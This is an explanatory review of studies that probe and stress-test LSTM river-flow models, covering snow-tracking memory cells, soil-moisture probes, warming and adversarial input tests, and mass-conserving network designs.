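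Recent weather alone is not enough to predict river flow. Meltwater can fill a river during a dry April week after a snowy winter, while the same river stays low in an equally dry week with the same temperatures after a dry winter. Soil moisture also matters, because a storm that soaks into dry ground in August may run straight off wet ground in January.

Conventional hydrological models, called process-based models, explicitly track this stored water. They add snow to a store on freezing days and release it as meltwater on warm ones. An LSTM receives no snow or soil water data, so it has to infer the relevant information from the weather and carry it forward in its cell state. For a memory cell to keep half of what it stored 145 days earlier, its forget gate must average about 0.995.

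### Cells that follow the snow

In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) trained a separate LSTM with ten memory cells for each of two American catchments. In one, 56 percent of precipitation falls in freezing weather, while the other gets no snow. They measured accuracy with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average flow. The networks scored 0.76 and 0.72 on years not used in training.

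The researchers first measured how far back the weather affected each prediction. They calculated integrated gradients for every input, added up the scores for each day, and looked for the earliest day on which the total changed by more than a small threshold. In the snowy catchment, the influence went back 10 to 20 days in summer and 140 to 150 days during the spring melt, roughly to the start of winter. In the snow-free catchment, it went back 10 to 15 days in the dry season and about 120 days in the wet season. These figures are approximate because a positive score for rain and a negative score for sunshine on the same day cancel out.

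Kratzert and colleagues then compared the memory cells with stored water. They had no measurements of snow or soil water, so they used the stores calculated by an established process-based model. Several cells in each network had a correlation above 0.5 with at least one store. Correlations with the groundwater store were higher in the catchment where groundwater contributes less to the river, and the researchers could not explain why.

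For one example year, they also used integrated gradients to find which inputs affected the cell that tracked the snow most closely. Precipitation raised the cell's value and sunshine lowered it, but both mattered only when temperatures were near or below freezing. The value began to rise in October and fell as the weather warmed.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since any cell that rises in winter and falls in summer will correlate with snow. But it shows only how weather affects the cell. Kratzert and colleagues did not change the cell's value and rerun the network, so they did not test whether the cell raises the predicted flow in spring.

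### Probes for 669 British catchments

An LSTM's representation of a store of water may also be spread over several cells. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) therefore fitted linear probes to the whole cell state in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*. They trained one LSTM with 64 memory cells on 669 catchments in Great Britain, using precipitation, temperature, potential evapotranspiration and 21 fixed facts about each catchment. Potential evapotranspiration is the amount of water that the air and plants could remove if the ground held plenty.

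The probes predicted snow depth and soil moisture at four depths, with target values from ERA5-Land, a global dataset that combines weather observations with a model of the land surface. Each probe used one set of weights for all the catchments. A probe with different weights for each catchment could have succeeded even if the network represented soil water differently in each one.

Lees and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they paired each catchment's cell state with the soil moisture of a different catchment. In the other, they shifted the data by 180 days. They fitted new probes each time and obtained these correlations:

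| Soil depth | Correct pairing | Wrong catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The correct pairing is clearly best, so the cell state contains information about the particular place and time. But much of the correlation is less specific. Wet and dry spells often cover most of Britain at once, so another catchment's state is also a good guide. The correlations that remain after a half-year shift probably reflect the seasons, because a new probe can reverse the sign of a yearly cycle.

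Neither control fits the same probe to the raw weather inputs. A running total of recent rain minus evaporation would follow soil moisture fairly well, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from training.

The median correlation for snow was 0.84 across the 33 catchments where more than 5 percent of precipitation falls as snow. Lees and colleagues describe this as 84 percent of the variance, but a correlation of 0.84 corresponds to about 71 percent. When they fitted the snow probe to all 669 catchments, its weights shrank to zero because so few have much snow.

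The probes tracked rises and falls in soil moisture better than its average level, which they often got wrong in unusually wet or dry catchments. Using a small neural network as the probe made this error much smaller. Agreement with satellite estimates of soil moisture was weaker, with a median correlation of 0.64, but the satellite estimates and ERA5-Land had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other.

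Lees and colleagues conclude that the LSTM gets "the right results for physically plausible reasons". Their probes, like any probes, support only the narrower claim that the network's state contains information about soil water and snow. The probes also don't show what the network would do in a warmer climate.

### Adding rain and warmth separately

Nobody has measured how these rivers would have flowed if the same years had been warmer. Metamorphic testing gets around this by using changes whose effect is known at least roughly. The tester changes an input, states in advance which way the output should move, and checks whether it does. In *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) used two such changes. If $Q(P,T)$ is the predicted flow for precipitation $P$ and temperature $T$, the responses are

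$$\Delta Q_P = Q(1.1P,\,T) - Q(P,\,T), \qquad \Delta Q_T = Q(P,\,T + 1\,^\circ\mathrm{C}) - Q(P,\,T)$$

Ten percent more precipitation should raise the flow. One degree of warming should lower it in warm, low-lying catchments, because more water evaporates. In cold, high catchments, warming should raise the flow early in the season, when snow melts sooner, and lower it later, when less snow remains. Brief exceptions can occur because the river's level affects how fast a flood wave travels.

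Reichert and colleagues trained an LSTM on 671 American catchments and compared it with two process-based models, GR4neige and HBV. They tested the models on 12 catchments, four at each of three altitude levels. They chose only catchments where all three models fitted the training years very well, so a poor fit can't explain the differences they found.

All the models responded to extra precipitation in the expected direction. In the high catchments, the LSTM's response to warming was also in the expected direction, though smaller and smoother than the other models' responses. But in the low catchments, warming often raised the LSTM's predicted flow, especially during floods, while the process-based models mostly predicted the expected decrease.

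The process-based models might share the experts' mistakes, so Reichert and colleagues retrained the LSTM in several ways. Removing some fixed facts about catchments, such as altitude, did not solve the problem, but restricting the training data did. The version trained on 515 catchments still mostly predicted more flow, while the one trained only on the 211 catchments with a mean altitude below 300 metres mostly predicted less. Every version fitted the historical flow very well.

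Reichert and colleagues conclude that including high catchments in the training set worsened the network's response in low ones. A plausible reason is that warmth often raises river flow in snowy catchments, and the network partly applied this pattern where there was no snow to melt. They did not examine the network's internals to test this explanation. They also found that removing still more catchments made the fit worse, so a smaller training set is not a general remedy.

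### Four degrees of warming around the Great Lakes

A model's response can have the right sign and still be far too large. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, tested the size of the response by raising temperatures by 4 °C in the weather records of 212 catchments around the Great Lakes and leaving precipitation unchanged.

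They used a known flaw in the Hamon method of calculating potential evapotranspiration. This method uses temperature and day length, while the Priestley–Taylor method also accounts for the energy available from sunlight. The two agree closely for the historical climate, but after 4 °C of warming the Hamon values are about 16 percent higher. Earlier research had found that methods based on temperature exaggerate the effect of warming. A model that has learned how evaporation works should therefore predict a smaller loss of flow from the Priestley–Taylor values than from the Hamon values.

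Three process-based models predicted median losses of 17 to 25 percent with Hamon estimates of potential evapotranspiration, but only 6 to 9 percent with Priestley–Taylor estimates. The ordinary LSTM, trained separately on each set, predicted similar losses with both, with a median of 20 percent for Priestley–Taylor. It had learned to rely on temperature, which had been almost as good a predictor in the past. The daily correlation between temperature and potential evapotranspiration was 0.94 for Hamon and 0.83 for Priestley–Taylor.

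Wi and Steinschneider also tested an LSTM that conserves mass. Its memory cells hold amounts of water, and every millimetre of precipitation must stay in a cell, flow into the river or leave through a "trash cell" that stands for evaporation and other losses. Conserving mass did not fix the problem. The network can still send any amount of water to the trash cell, and its losses still depended little on which method was used to estimate potential evapotranspiration.

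They then limited the trash cell. If $h_{D,t}$ is the water sent there on day $t$, and $E_t$ is the potential evapotranspiration, the predicted flow becomes

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{d=1}^{D-1} h_{d,t} + \max(0,\; h_{D,t} - E_t)$$

If the network sends 5 millimetres to the trash cell on a day when only 3 could evaporate, the other 2 go back to the river. With this limit, the predicted losses closely followed those of the process-based models for both methods. Part of this agreement follows from the design, since the limit makes the losses depend directly on potential evapotranspiration. The limit reduced accuracy very little. On catchments and years left out of training, all three LSTMs had nearly the same median score, and all did much better than process-based models that used settings from nearby catchments.

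Wi and Steinschneider also tested an LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States, including much warmer places, because training on a wider range of climates might improve its predictions. For catchments in the Great Lakes region, it predicted a median loss of about 25 percent.

To find out why, they compared pairs of American catchments with nearly equal precipitation. A catchment 4 °C warmer than its partner has about 20 percent less flow on average, but also gets about 9 percent more sunlight. The network appears to have treated a warmed catchment like one that had always been warmer and sunnier. The loss of flow it predicted would be about right for moving the catchment south, but is too large for a rise in temperature alone.

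### Small changes chosen to do the most harm

The warming tests make a large, simple change. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) instead applies very small changes chosen to make the prediction worse. The study covers 1,347 German catchments and compares one LSTM with HBV. If $J$ is the squared error of the predicted flow, the altered weather is

$$X' = X + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J)$$

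With $\epsilon = 0.2$, each day's temperature changes by 0.2 °C, and its precipitation and potential evapotranspiration each change by 0.2 millimetres, in whichever direction increases the error. The researchers set any resulting negative amounts of water to zero. These changes are smaller than the typical difference between two weather datasets for the same place.

They measured accuracy with the Kling-Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation with errors in the average and the variability of the flow, and equals 1 for a perfect prediction. The LSTM's median score fell from 0.833 to 0.728 and HBV's from 0.681 to 0.517, so the altered LSTM still did better than the unaltered HBV. The LSTM also lost less accuracy than HBV in catchments where the two models had started with similar scores. Both models were more sensitive in dry catchments.

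The effect on predicted flow grew almost in proportion to $\epsilon$. In one catchment that the researchers studied closely, the average activity of most of the LSTM's 254 hidden units did too, and HBV's water stores behaved similarly. This indicates that the LSTM has no sudden jumps close to ordinary weather. It does not reveal how the network works because, as the researchers point out, almost any smooth model looks linear if the changes are small enough.

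Low sensitivity isn't always good: as the study notes, a model that always predicted zero flow would be perfectly robust. The LSTM of Reichert and colleagues responded less strongly than process-based models in high catchments, and nobody knows which response was closer to the truth. The German LSTM may be robust partly because it responds too weakly. The study therefore recommends metamorphic tests to check whether the responses have physically sensible signs and sizes.

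Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, have since assembled 37 similar tests, covering the conservation of mass, energy and momentum. The paper calls them "probes", although they use only a model's inputs and outputs. One test raises the temperature by 3 °C, leaves precipitation unchanged, and requires the predicted flow to fall by at least a tenth of the increase in potential evapotranspiration. Only 11 of the tests could be applied to a flood-forecasting LSTM whose sole output was flow, and it failed 6 of them.

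Process-based models also failed many tests, passing 76 percent of those that applied to them, compared with 74 percent for models that use machine learning. The 74 percent figure is weak evidence about LSTMs, because five of the seven machine-learning models were versions of a single mass-conserving network of another type. Li and colleagues also showed why accuracy is a poor substitute for such tests. A simple model with a hidden loss of 15 percent of its water still had a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.93, compared with 0.97 for one that lost none.

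### A readable snow state and a wrong response

A network can represent snow accurately and still respond wrongly to warming. Suppose that in the historical data each extra degree comes with some extra sunshine, and that the warmth and the sunshine each increase evaporation by 0.05 millimetres a day. A network could fit these data by subtracting 0.10 millimetres per degree and giving sunshine no weight. If we then warm the input by 4 °C and leave sunshine unchanged, the network removes 0.4 millimetres a day instead of 0.2. A snow probe could be perfectly accurate before and after the warming, because the mistake is in how the network handles evaporation.

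The national LSTM in the Great Lakes study may be a real example. Warming should melt snow sooner, so that more of the year's flow arrives early. This network's shift in timing was closer to the process-based models than that of any LSTM trained only on the Great Lakes. Wi and Steinschneider connect this to the finding by Lees and colleagues that LSTMs can represent snow. But the same network greatly overestimated the total loss of water. Wi and Steinschneider did not probe its state for snow, and none of these studies fitted a snow probe to an LSTM and then warmed that same LSTM's input.

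That experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could fit the snow probe on historical weather, warm the input and check whether the snowpack estimated from the network's state melts earlier. Changing the state along the probe's direction would then test whether the network relies on that direction to predict the spring flow.

The input tests exposed errors that the probes were unlikely to find. Lees and colleagues probed for stores of water, but evaporation is a flow out of those stores. Reichert and colleagues found the wrong sign in catchments with almost no snow, where a snow probe would be uninformative. Probes also describe the state under recorded weather, in which temperature and sunshine rise and fall together. A network that attributes the effect of one to the other can therefore have a nearly correct state on every day in the record.

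Looking inside the networks revealed things that the input tests could not, such as which cells follow the snow and the fact that several cells carry similar information. It also exposed a fault when Wi and Steinschneider compared the water in the trash cell with separate estimates of actual evaporation. In the mass-conserving LSTM without the limit, the trash cell sometimes received two to five times as much water as the estimates allowed, although the network predicted flow well. This check did not need a probe because the designers had defined the cell's meaning in advance. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) similarly compares the cell states of mass-conserving networks with independent data on snow and soil moisture.

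### A bad mechanism or unfamiliar weather

Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge that their test warms the temperature record but leaves sunshine, humidity and wind unchanged, which breaks the usual relationships among these variables. A strange response might therefore reflect only the unrealistic weather in the inputs.

The national LSTM overestimated the loss even though it had trained on catchments as far south as 26 degrees north, so unfamiliar temperatures alone can't explain the results. The unfamiliar condition was a warmer catchment that was no sunnier. The historical data contain few such cases, so the network could not learn from them to separate the effects of temperature and sunshine. The rule it learned works where the two keep their usual relationship, but is wrong for predicting the effect of temperature alone.

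The retraining by Reichert and colleagues supports the same conclusion. All their LSTMs received the same artificially warmed weather for the low catchments, but the sign of the response depended on which catchments each network was trained on, so the artificial input does not force a network to give the wrong answer. Several rules fitted the historical data equally well, and the choice of training catchments influenced which one the network learned. A network that gives the expected sign may still have learned the wrong mechanism.

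The expected response can also be wrong. Hydrologists are confident that more evaporation means less water in the river, but less sure about other effects. In the Great Lakes study, some process-based models predicted that warming would raise the flow in dry periods and others predicted that it would lower it, so there was no agreed response to test an LSTM against. Even the agreed response to evaporation assumes that vegetation and soil stay the same. A network trained on many climates could in principle learn how they change, and its predictions would then correctly differ from those of a model that holds them fixed.

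How much the failure matters depends on how the LSTM is used. In next week's flood forecast, temperature and sunshine will mostly keep their usual relationship, so the LSTM's shortcut may do little harm. But a planner estimating a river's flow in 2080 can't rely on that relationship. For that purpose, Wi and Steinschneider recommend testing networks on output from climate models, in which all the weather variables change together in a physically consistent way. A failure on such a test could not be explained by an impossible combination of inputs.

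Some hydrologists prefer to build the physics into the network. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, report that models combining process equations with machine learning generalize better to warmer climates than models using either alone. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) describes a process-based model that matches deep learning's accuracy on three continents, so the accuracy advantage of pure LSTMs may also be shrinking.
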